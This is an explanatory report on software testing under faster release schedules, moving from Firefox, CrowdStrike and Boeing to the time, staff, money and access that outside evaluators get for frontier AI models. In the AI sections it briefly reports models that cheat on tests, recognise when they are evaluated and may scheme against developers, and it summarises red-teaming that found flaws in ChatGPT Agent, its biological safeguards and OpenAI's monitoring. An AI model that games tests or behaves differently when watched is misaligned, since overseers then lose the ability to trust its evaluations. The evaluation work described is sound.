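The first row is the most encouraging, but with only 36 versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, and they counted only bugs linked to crashes. Most of the older versions were small maintenance updates, and the six-week versions added new code at about the same rate as those updates. The comparison is therefore mostly between small releases, so it can't show what happens when a company shortens the testing of a large one.

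Firefox also crashed sooner after starting up. One engineer blamed big changes made around Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule. The other suspected problems from merging separate lines of development, of which Mozilla had about 30 at a time. If the first engineer is right, the faster schedule contributed little to these crashes.

Repairs may seem faster partly because teams are putting off the harder bugs. Suppose five bugs take 5 days each to fix and five take 40 days. A team that fixes all ten has a median repair time of 22.5 days. If it puts off the five hard ones, the median falls to 5 days, though nobody is working any faster. One of the engineers said that under the new schedule, the harder bugs "get pushed out to later releases".

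### Six weeks between releases, eighteen weeks of testing

Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but each one took at least 18 weeks to reach the general public because it first spent six weeks in each of three test channels. Mozilla kept this pace by working on several versions at once.

The first channel had roughly 100,000 users, the second 1 million, the third 10 million, and the final release over 100 million. Suppose a bug crashes the browser for one user in 10 million each day. Over six weeks, it has a 34% chance of appearing at all in the first channel. It would appear about four times in the second and about 42 times in the third. A small test team working for a year would probably never encounter it.

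Users are a poor substitute for testers at finding failures that don't interrupt what they are doing. They will report a crash but may never notice that the browser has sent their password to a stranger.

### Fewer testers and narrower tests

Mozilla also had volunteers and staff work through a list of scripted tests, such as pressing the Back button twice and checking that the right page appeared. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of these tests from 2006 to 2012, most of them manual.

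Testers ran almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, but only 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. In total, 6,010 people tested the versions on the old schedule, and 105 tested those on the new, faster one. But the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127.

Part of this decline has innocent explanations. A version that stays in use for a year attracts more volunteers than one that lasts six weeks. Mozilla also automated many of the simpler tests when it switched, and it nearly doubled its team of contract testers. But after Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for release length and gradual changes in the project, the new schedule still had fewer testers and fewer different tests per day.

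A Mozilla test engineer said the team had "had to cut the fat", concentrating on the areas most likely to fail and paying less attention to older features. The engineer considered the narrow focus a strength because testers could examine a few risky areas in depth. But the small group did not represent the variety of Firefox's users, and some problems were discovered only after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

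Successive releases also shared more tests and testers than before. When the same people repeat a test on similar software, they tend to miss the same defects, as two testers can, so each repeat adds less than an independent test would. Repeats do catch old features that have stopped working, which was the main purpose of this list.

Together, the Firefox studies show that a company can drop most of its scripted manual tests without a clear rise in crash-related bugs. Perhaps the dropped tests rarely found anything, since about 98% of all test runs passed. Or they may have protected people with old computers or unusual settings, whose problems would barely affect the totals.

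### Other evidence on speed

Mozilla claimed soon after the switch that small, frequent releases improve quality. The broader evidence for this is mixed. *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks* (2025) studied packages of reusable code in Maven, a large public collection. Packages with fewer than two releases a year relied on other code with an average of 20 known security flaws, while those with more than ten releases a year had fewer than five. This correlation does not necessarily mean that faster releases made the packages safer, because a project with active, careful maintainers will probably both release often and replace outdated components. The flaws were also in borrowed code, so the figures are weak evidence of how well anyone had tested the packages themselves.

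Coding agents are language models that write and run software. Each depends on a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), developers change these harnesses extremely quickly, but the agents do not consistently improve as a result.

### Does a second pair of eyes help?

Another programmer often has to read and approve a change before it reaches the testers. This code review is an obvious place to save time when deadlines are short. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) tested whether parts of a program with less review had more defects after release. It covered four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images.

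Less-reviewed parts tended to have more defects, but the link was statistically clear in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, the researchers' model predicted at least one defect in a typical part if reviewers had examined less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had examined less than 6%. Careless review seemed to matter more. Where programmers had approved at least 84% of their own changes, the model predicted five additional defects. These predictions are less precise than they sound because the researchers rounded every positive fraction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 0.1 defects became one.

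The difference is smaller in the raw numbers for Qt 5.0. Reviewers had examined every change in 1,201 of its parts, and 222 of those, or 18%, had defects after release. Of the 138 other parts, 32 had defects, or 23%. In a later study, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh also found a link between the reviewers' expertise and the number of defects.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and on Google's Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other facts the model included. For example, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects, which could make a lack of discussion look more harmful than it was. Models without any measures of review predicted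 defects as well or better. The best predictors were a part's size, its past defects and who had written it. When the researchers showed McIntosh their results, he agreed that measures of review were unlikely to explain more than these traditional ones.

This weakens the claim that patchy review causes defects, but it doesn't show that a company could safely stop reviewing code. Reviewers had examined 98% of changes to Qt 5.0, and Chrome requires a review of every change, so both studies compare high levels of review with slightly higher ones. A team that stopped reviewing half of its changes would be far outside this range, and its programmers might also take less care if they no longer expected a colleague to read their work.

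### When small changes make up for shorter tests

Frequent releases can reduce the number of defects because programmers feel less pressure to rush. They are less likely to squeeze in a feature that isn't ready if the next release is six weeks away rather than a year. The Mozilla engineers said it had become easier to switch off a doubtful feature and ship the rest.

Frequent releases can also limit the harm from each bug by getting fixes to users sooner. Suppose shorter testing raises the number of bugs that reach users from 50 to 80 a year. On the old schedule, each bug affects users for 60 days before it is fixed, for a total of 3,000 bug-days. If the new schedule cuts that to 20 days, the total falls to 1,600, and users are better off despite the additional bugs. If fixes still take 60 days, the total rises to 4,800.

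Faster releases do not always get repairs to users sooner. da Costa, Treude and colleagues (2017) found that completed Firefox fixes took a median of 57 days longer to reach a release under the fast schedule than under the old one. Some users don't install repairs at all. Almost 20% of Firefox users stayed on outdated versions for a long time, many of them companies that could not check their own systems against a new browser every six weeks. Mozilla eventually created an edition with a slower release schedule for them.

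The calculation also assumes that a bug does a little harm each day. If it does all its harm at once, for instance by leaking a customer's medical records, then a quick repair comes too late and 80 bugs are worse than 50. The same is true if the developer can't withdraw the product, as when it publishes an AI model's weights. And if harm takes years to appear, as it did with the savings banks' construction loans, a company could make dozens of releases before anyone noticed a problem.

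### CrowdStrike and the missing first stage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small but faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and millions of them crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

The update was a small file of instructions for detecting attacks, one of many that CrowdStrike sent out separately from its main program. According to its review, the company relied on earlier tests, its good experience with similar files and an automatic checker. The checker had its own bug and passed the file. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages but sent these files to all customers at once.

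CrowdStrike withdrew the file within two hours, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of its customers and waited an hour, it would probably have spared nearly all the others. It has since said it will release such files in stages. More testers might have found the fault, but a short delay between stages would have prevented most of the damage even if they had missed it.

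Staged release works well for a fault like this one, which was immediately obvious, but less well for faults that appear rarely or that an attacker has to discover, because the first users may see nothing wrong.

### Boeing's missing bolts

Aircraft makers can't test on a small share of passengers first, so they depend more on inspection in the factory. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing. Factory workers had removed the panel to allow a repair and had not made the required record, so nobody knew to inspect the panel after workers put it back.

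In 2025, the board concluded that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, for not making sure that Boeing dealt with repeated problems of this kind.

An extra inspector would have helped prevent the accident only if someone had told them that the panel needed inspecting, or if they had been free to look for unrecorded work. The accident is often blamed on cuts to inspectors. In 2019 Boeing planned to drop many quality inspectors' checks, arguing that better tools and methods made them unnecessary, and the workers' union objected. But the company says that by 2024 it had more inspectors than before the pandemic. Current and former employees have also alleged that managers pressed inspectors to overlook faults. That may be true, but the board's account of the missing bolts does not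 depend on it.

The regulator also lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Critics blamed this arrangement after two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that involved a design flaw. The missing bolts were a manufacturing error on one aircraft, so they are weak evidence about who should approve designs.

A single accident also can't show how often Boeing makes such errors. If an event has happened once, the standard 95% confidence interval for the number to expect over the same period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The true rate could therefore be more than five times as high as one per period, or about 40 times lower. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because people chose to study this factory after the accident happened. To measure the effect of cutting inspectors, researchers would need a comparison like the one between savings banks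 in the Ninth District and those elsewhere.

### Two American test teams in 2025

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office of operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The office oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress. Hegseth justified the cut by saying that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that a smaller one would save money.

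The armed services run most weapons trials themselves, so the cut mainly reduced independent oversight. The number of trials might stay the same while fewer outsiders check whether they are realistic. Any effect on the weapons could take years to appear, because many of those now in development will not be used in combat for a long time.

Earlier that year, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended contracts that supplied some of its red-team staff. These teams test the networks of government bodies and other important organisations. People who had worked on the contracts said whole teams had lost their jobs. CISA replied that its red team was still operating and that it had removed duplicated work. Both statements could be true if CISA kept its own employees and dropped the contractors.

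No one appears to have published a measurement of how either cut affected safety. Counting the problems that the remaining staff report would not measure this, because a smaller staff can miss problems that still exist, just as a shortage of nuclear inspectors could make power plants look safer. CISA could learn more by randomly choosing which organisations on its waiting list to test, then comparing how often real attackers broke into the tested and untested organisations over the next few years.

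### Deming's case against inspection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, whose ideas influenced Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, thought companies relied far too much on inspection. By the time an inspector finds a faulty part, the factory has already paid to make it. Deming urged managers to improve the process so it produced fewer faults. He also warned that adding inspectors can make each person less careful, because everyone assumes somebody else will catch the mistake.

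Deming's argument fits part of the evidence. Boeing needed workers to record the removed panel more than it needed another inspection at the end, and Mozilla's programmers learned of many faults from automatic tests before the software reached a human tester. In the earlier equation for escaped defects, his approach lowers the number introduced instead of raising the share found.

He did not want to abolish inspection, however. In *Out of the Crisis*, he gives a rule for deciding when it is worth the cost. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting a faulty one through. Skipping the inspection saves k₁ but leads to an expected loss of p × k₂. In the simplest case, a company should therefore inspect every item if

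**p > k₁/k₂**

and none if p is lower. If an inspection costs $2 and a faulty part costs $1,000, inspection pays for itself when more than one part in 500 is faulty. A factory that has reduced its faults to one in 5,000 can reasonably stop.

The result is very different if a fault could cause a disaster. If the same $2 inspection guards against a $10 million loss, the company should stop inspecting only when fewer than one part in 5 million is faulty. By the rule of three, it would need about 15 million consecutive fault-free inspections to be confident of that. Deming made an exception for products, such as complicated computer chips, in which some faults are unavoidable but customers can't accept them.

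The rule also assumes that p is stable. A factory that has made the same part for years can estimate p well, but a company that changes its product every few weeks has to show that the old estimate still applies, which it can't do without inspecting. Before reducing inspection, a company therefore needs a measure of defects that doesn't come from the inspectors it plans to remove, such as automatic crash reports or warranty claims. It should also keep inspecting a random sample to notice if the process gets worse.

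The company must then be able to limit the damage from anything it misses. For software, that means releasing to a few users first, waiting long enough for problems to appear and being able to undo the change even on a computer that has crashed. Reducing inspection gradually also helps. A company with ten similar product lines could cut inspection on five, chosen at random, and see whether customers report more faults in those than in the other five. It would need to keep its experienced inspectors until the results were in, because they are hard to replace, as the regulators who took over from the Little Rock supervisors discovered.

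## Has testing capacity at AI developers been cut?

The Pentagon announced that it was halving its test office, but AI developers rarely disclose how many people test their models or what the work costs. Outsiders therefore have to look for evidence of cuts in system cards, evaluators' reports and complaints to journalists. Whether capacity has been cut depends on whether it is measured in time, people, money or access. Some evaluators have had less time with models before release. But the evaluator METR has far more money than it had two years ago, and a few evaluators have begun to work inside AI developers.

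### Days and weeks before release

The fullest list of evaluation windows comes from miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports from 2023 to April 2026. The author built it with an AI model, spot-checked the entries and advises readers to verify them in the original documents. These are the main entries since 2024:

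| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time reported | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Access before launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
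| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Work |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing |
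| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints |

An evaluator may have less time to test a model than the period between receiving it and its launch. METR received o1-preview nine days before its launch but stopped testing after six days. For Opus 4.5, the US government's evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Testing capacity also depends on the number of testers, since seventy experts working for two days put in more hours than six working for three weeks. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5, but it is OpenAI's largest investor and so is hardly an independent evaluator.

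The list mixes different evaluators and kinds of work, so a trend across all its rows would mean little. Following one evaluator at one developer is safer. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that came out only three months after GPT-5 and may have needed less new work.

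The UK institute had less time to test Anthropic's Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.5. It had eight days with Opus 4.5, including six weekdays, and three working days with Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. CAISI had one week with each model.

For many models, neither the developer nor the evaluator disclosed how long outside testing lasted, and these omissions may not be random. Developers have more reason to publicise a long testing period than a short one, while evaluators who had only a few days have reason to mention it as a caveat. The list is therefore good evidence that some testing periods were very short, but not of how long they typically were.

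Losing a few days can do disproportionate harm when a testing window is already short, because evaluators need part of it to prepare. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators use longer windows to design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. If preparation takes three days, shortening the window from 15 days to six (a 60% cut) reduces the time left for testing from 12 days to three (a 75% cut).

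### What testers told reporters

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", and some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI said it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of nearly final models, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

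Using GPT-4 as the comparison makes the contrast look as large as possible, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launching it, the longest lead time on miclchen's list. But METR's testing time at OpenAI grew that spring, from seven days for GPT-4.5 to at least 15 for o3. Both accounts could be right, since the newspaper's sources may have included staff or contractors whose schedules changed differently from METR's.

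The claim about biological weapons is harder to judge. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* quotes a system card from earlier that year in which OpenAI reported several biology evaluations and warned that models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. So OpenAI had not abandoned these tests, but this doesn't show whether they were rigorous.

Testers made similar complaints in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

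Such a cap can matter as much as the number of days. Suppose the connection allows 1,680 test runs a week. If one evaluator uses all of them without a failure, they can rule out failure rates above about 0.18%, by the rule of three. If four evaluators share the same week equally, each gets 420 runs and can only rule out rates above about 0.7%, unless they pool their results.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all seemed to exist because companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on their good side. This plausibly explains the first two, but computing would still be expensive if the law guaranteed access, unless developers also had to pay for it.

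These reports are evidence that some testers felt they had too little time, but neither includes a count. They may also overrepresent those testers, since people who had enough time had less reason to contact a journalist.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, is the clearest case of an evaluator running short of time. Anthropic gave it a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. That left Apollo at most eight working days with the second checkpoint, and Apollo has indicated that it had less.

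Apollo concluded that it would need to develop more experiments, which would take significant time, so it declined to give any formal assessment. The model's system card disclosed this, and Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

Time was probably not the only problem. Even the four weeks that METR had with GPT-5 would have been too short if the necessary experiments needed two months. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators then have to work out how a model would behave if it didn't know anyone was watching, and their existing tests may not be enough for that. A testing period that was long enough for last year's model can therefore be too short for this year's.

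Apollo's decision left a question open. It does not show that a dangerous defect escaped, or that Apollo found a fault that Anthropic then ignored. By declining, Apollo also avoided publishing a weak test that readers might have mistaken for reassurance. But anyone who measured outside testing by counting the organisations with early access would still have included Apollo.

### People

Developers' own staff do most of the testing, and outsiders know little about how many people do this work. The staffing changes that reach the news are poor evidence of whether testing capacity has been cut. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after creating it, but this did not directly reduce the testing of new releases, because the team mainly researched how to control future AI systems smarter than people. The three dismissals in autumn 2026 barely changed the size of OpenAI's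 workforce, though they may have affected its work with outside evaluators.

Outside evaluators have been hiring. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. METR hired researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff that spring, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. The six researchers it agreed to place inside Anthropic are more than a tenth of that number.

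METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organization is short of researchers rather than money. At the time, it had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Evaluators also lose potential recruits to the companies they check. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes AI companies hiring prominent outside economists and philosophers, who gain higher pay and a view of decisions that outsiders can't see. Those hires weren't model testers, but the same attractions apply to testers. If a tester leaves an outside evaluator for a developer's red team, the total number of testers stays the same, but the share working outside developers falls.

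Government capacity came under threat in early 2025. On the first day of Donald Trump's second administration, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. Virtually everyone at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was on probation. The personnel office later clarified that it was not directing agencies to fire these employees, and Hyperdimensional reported that the dismissals did not happen. If they had, the institute would have lost almost all its expertise at once, much as the Little Rock office did.

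The two government institutes, CAISI and its British counterpart, have kept testing models. Both evaluated Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the British institute also tested Opus 5. But a list of tested models doesn't show whether either institute had more or fewer people working on each one. Judging that would require staffing figures for their testing teams, because an institute's total budget also pays for research and other work.

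### Money

CNBC found from METR's tax filing that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but the increase is almost certainly large. In late 2025, METR had estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total (METR's *Progress Report* (2025)). The commitments come to nearly five times that total.

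These sums fit Barnes's view that finding researchers is a bigger constraint than funding. At METR's top advertised salary, $71 million would pay about 140 researchers for a year, before computing and other costs. METR has at most about a third that many staff.

Anthropic and Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, nearly 30 times what METR received in 2024. However, "AI safety" covers much more than testing, and the companies may invest less than they expect.

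Useful tests are also becoming more expensive. Larger tests need more computing power, and many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators have to build harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a test in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for it. The flaws alone for a 50-flaw test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and the higher figure matches the whole amount METR wanted for one line of work in 2026.

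Even the best-funded outside evaluators have far less money than the companies they check. CNBC notes that the leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR's $71 million is less than 0.5% of even $20 billion. This comparison doesn't show how much testing is enough, since a good test may cost far less than the model, but it makes it hard to blame short tests on developers' lack of money.

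### More to test

OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4. In the next 23 months, it released at least six more models or pairs of models, about one every four months, according to miclchen's list. The true pace was faster because the list leaves out models with no disclosed window.

The pace of improvement seems to have risen along with the number of releases, at least at Anthropic. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks in 2026 and found that its models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* More releases need not mean more to check if each contains less that is new, as at Firefox, but the faster growth in scores is evidence that Anthropic wasn't merely releasing the same progress in smaller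 pieces. Benchmark scores don't measure the number of defects, so the finding doesn't show that the testing load has doubled.

Better models also require longer tests. In late 2025, most of METR's tasks for measuring models' abilities took a human expert eight hours or less. Frontier models could already complete many of them, so METR had to write longer ones.

A count of releases leaves out some of the testing load. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it used internally but had not released by early November. Without release dates, these models had no pre-release window to measure at that point.

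### Deeper access for a few

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of its workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and lets evaluators retrain the model. In January 2026, they wrote that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, though some had recently gained more time and a view of the model's reasoning.

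Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer almost immediately, although this doesn't help with dangerous answers they haven't thought of.

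In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents. METR then studied Anthropic for 11 weeks that autumn. Under the agreed terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the study improved METR's understanding of the company more than the public's (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

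OpenAI's embedded assessments extend this kind of access to more evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to start in December 2026. The nonprofit's staff will be able to study a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, read the models' unedited reasoning, and review records of earlier training and tests. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, and it will publicly report which requests OpenAI declines.

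Apollo's project at OpenAI is longer than a three-day window. Six people working for four months would put in roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the same team in three days. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team's work will cover training, tests and internal use.

Embedded work gives evaluators who study deception and loss of control much more access. It doesn't replace a biologist's tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Evaluators with few staff may have to give up some release testing to do embedded work, though there is no evidence yet that any have done so.

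Some evaluators disagree that testing should centre on release dates. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a smart model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for this kind of risk than testing one model at its launch. If they are right, having less time to test before release matters less for these risks than it seems. It still matters a great deal for misuse by the public, because most people can't misuse a model until its developer releases it.

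### Is there a minimum?

Two documents from 2025 both give 20 business days as a figure for testing time. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, says at least that long is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, says it is often necessary for very new kinds of system.

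Few of the known testing windows come close to the period in the Code. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 weekdays before its release but describes only three weeks of work. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's period. That doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the period applies to most evaluations, not all, and the company's own testers may have had longer.

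The Code is vaguer about access. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can range from current best practice to something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in ability and white-box for the largest advances. This would make the rule clearer, but someone would still have to judge the size of an advance before running the tests that would measure it.

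The American measures mostly concern who does the checking and leave the amount open:

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Does it fix an amount of testing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Only those that sign | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| AEF-1 (2025) | No | At least 20 business days, "often", for very new systems |
| California's two laws (2026) | They mainly concern evaluators | Not when signed |
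| White House accord (2026) | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Still a bill in October 2026 | It would have licensed evaluators test companies against safety criteria |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of evaluators. He left two harder questions to a group of experts due to report in November: whether the most powerful developers should be required to have embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

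The one-page White House accord, which leading developers signed the same month, encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company could keep this promise by having a single evaluator visit for a week. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded assessments, according to ITPro.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a more far-reaching bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It draws on a proposal from the policy nonprofit Fathom for the government to license independent organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI has supported that part of the bill.

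The US government has also extended the time available for testing, though no written rule sets a minimum. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of its hacking abilities, and officials approved early customers one by one. Hashim called this a de facto licensing regime without defined standards for when a model is safe to release. Evaluators can use a delay like this only if they keep their access and have enough staff.

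None of these measures sets a minimum number of testers or test runs. A developer could meet a 20-day standard by giving one evaluator a slow, shared connection for four weeks. A standard that set minimums for several of these quantities would be harder to meet without substantial testing, though it could also waste scarce testers' time on minor updates.

### What fell, what rose and what is unknown

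| | Fell | Rose | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | UK institute's window at Anthropic, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | METR's time at OpenAI, from late 2024 to August 2025 | Typical window across all developers |
| People | No broad fall established | Staff at METR and Vals AI | Developers' internal testers; staff per model at government institutes |
| Money | No broad fall established | METR's funding | Developers' spending on testing |
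| Access | Some testers report tight usage limits, with no earlier figures for comparison | Access for METR at four developers | Access for most other evaluators |

The evidence is more consistent with a relative cut, in which testing capacity grows more slowly than the work, than with developers cutting testing across the board. Models have arrived more often and become harder to test, while evaluators have struggled to hire even when they had money. But most testing happens inside the developers, which mostly keep secret how many testers they have and how many hours those testers spend on each model. If those teams have grown as fast as the work, there may have been no cut overall, even though Apollo ran out of time.

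## What has AI testing caught, and what has it missed?

A few tests of AI systems have public records of both the effort and the result. There are too few to estimate an average return on testing, but they show what kinds of defects testers found, roughly how much work it took, and how testers missed others. Some of the best-documented tests involve ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer for its user.

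### Two flaws that looked harmless

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it learn how the system was built. It later red-teamed the released product and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

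CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections would block an attack. It developed a working attack, which succeeded about half the time, only after further analysis. A team with less time might have stopped at the first conclusion and reported two minor faults, and OpenAI would have had less reason to fix them quickly. Extra testing time can therefore raise the share of defects that engineers fix as well as the share that testers find.

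CAISI caught these defects, but the public was already using the product, so whoever had tested it before release had missed them.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. It began in May 2025, two months before the first release, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week until August. The institute tested prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the software that detects dangerous requests.

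The institute also had unusually deep access. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, use versions of the models without some of their guardrails and have individual protections switched off. OpenAI also disabled the system that would normally have banned its accounts. This access let the testers find some failures that a malicious user would have found much harder to discover. It makes each hour of testing more productive, but it also means that not every flaw on the list was likely to be exploited in a real attack.

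A third group, the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours, as VentureBeat reported.

| Tester | Known effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Early access, then red-teaming after release; hours not given | Two flaws, which together allowed a working attack |
| UK AISI | About three months; team size not given | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |

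This table doesn't give a reliable figure for hours of testing per flaw, because the three groups had different access and were looking for different things. FAR.AI found one partial vulnerability every 13 hours. OpenAI says internal and external testers spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, and at FAR.AI's rate they would have found about 375. But testers usually find the easy flaws first, so the rate falls, and a partial vulnerability is not equivalent to a working attack.

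A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* argued that because OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities red-teamers found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. OpenAI's September account partly answers this. It says that towards the end of the work, the UK institute needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across many requests, and set off many alarms while developing one. In ordinary use, those alarms would probably have led to a ban. This is better evidence of improvement than the number of repairs because it shows how hard the safeguards were to beat afterwards.

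All of this comes from OpenAI's description of its own product, though NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements. UK AISI welcomed the account and says its testers work with developers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards.

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, just two researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI says it has patched them.

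### A test of the testers

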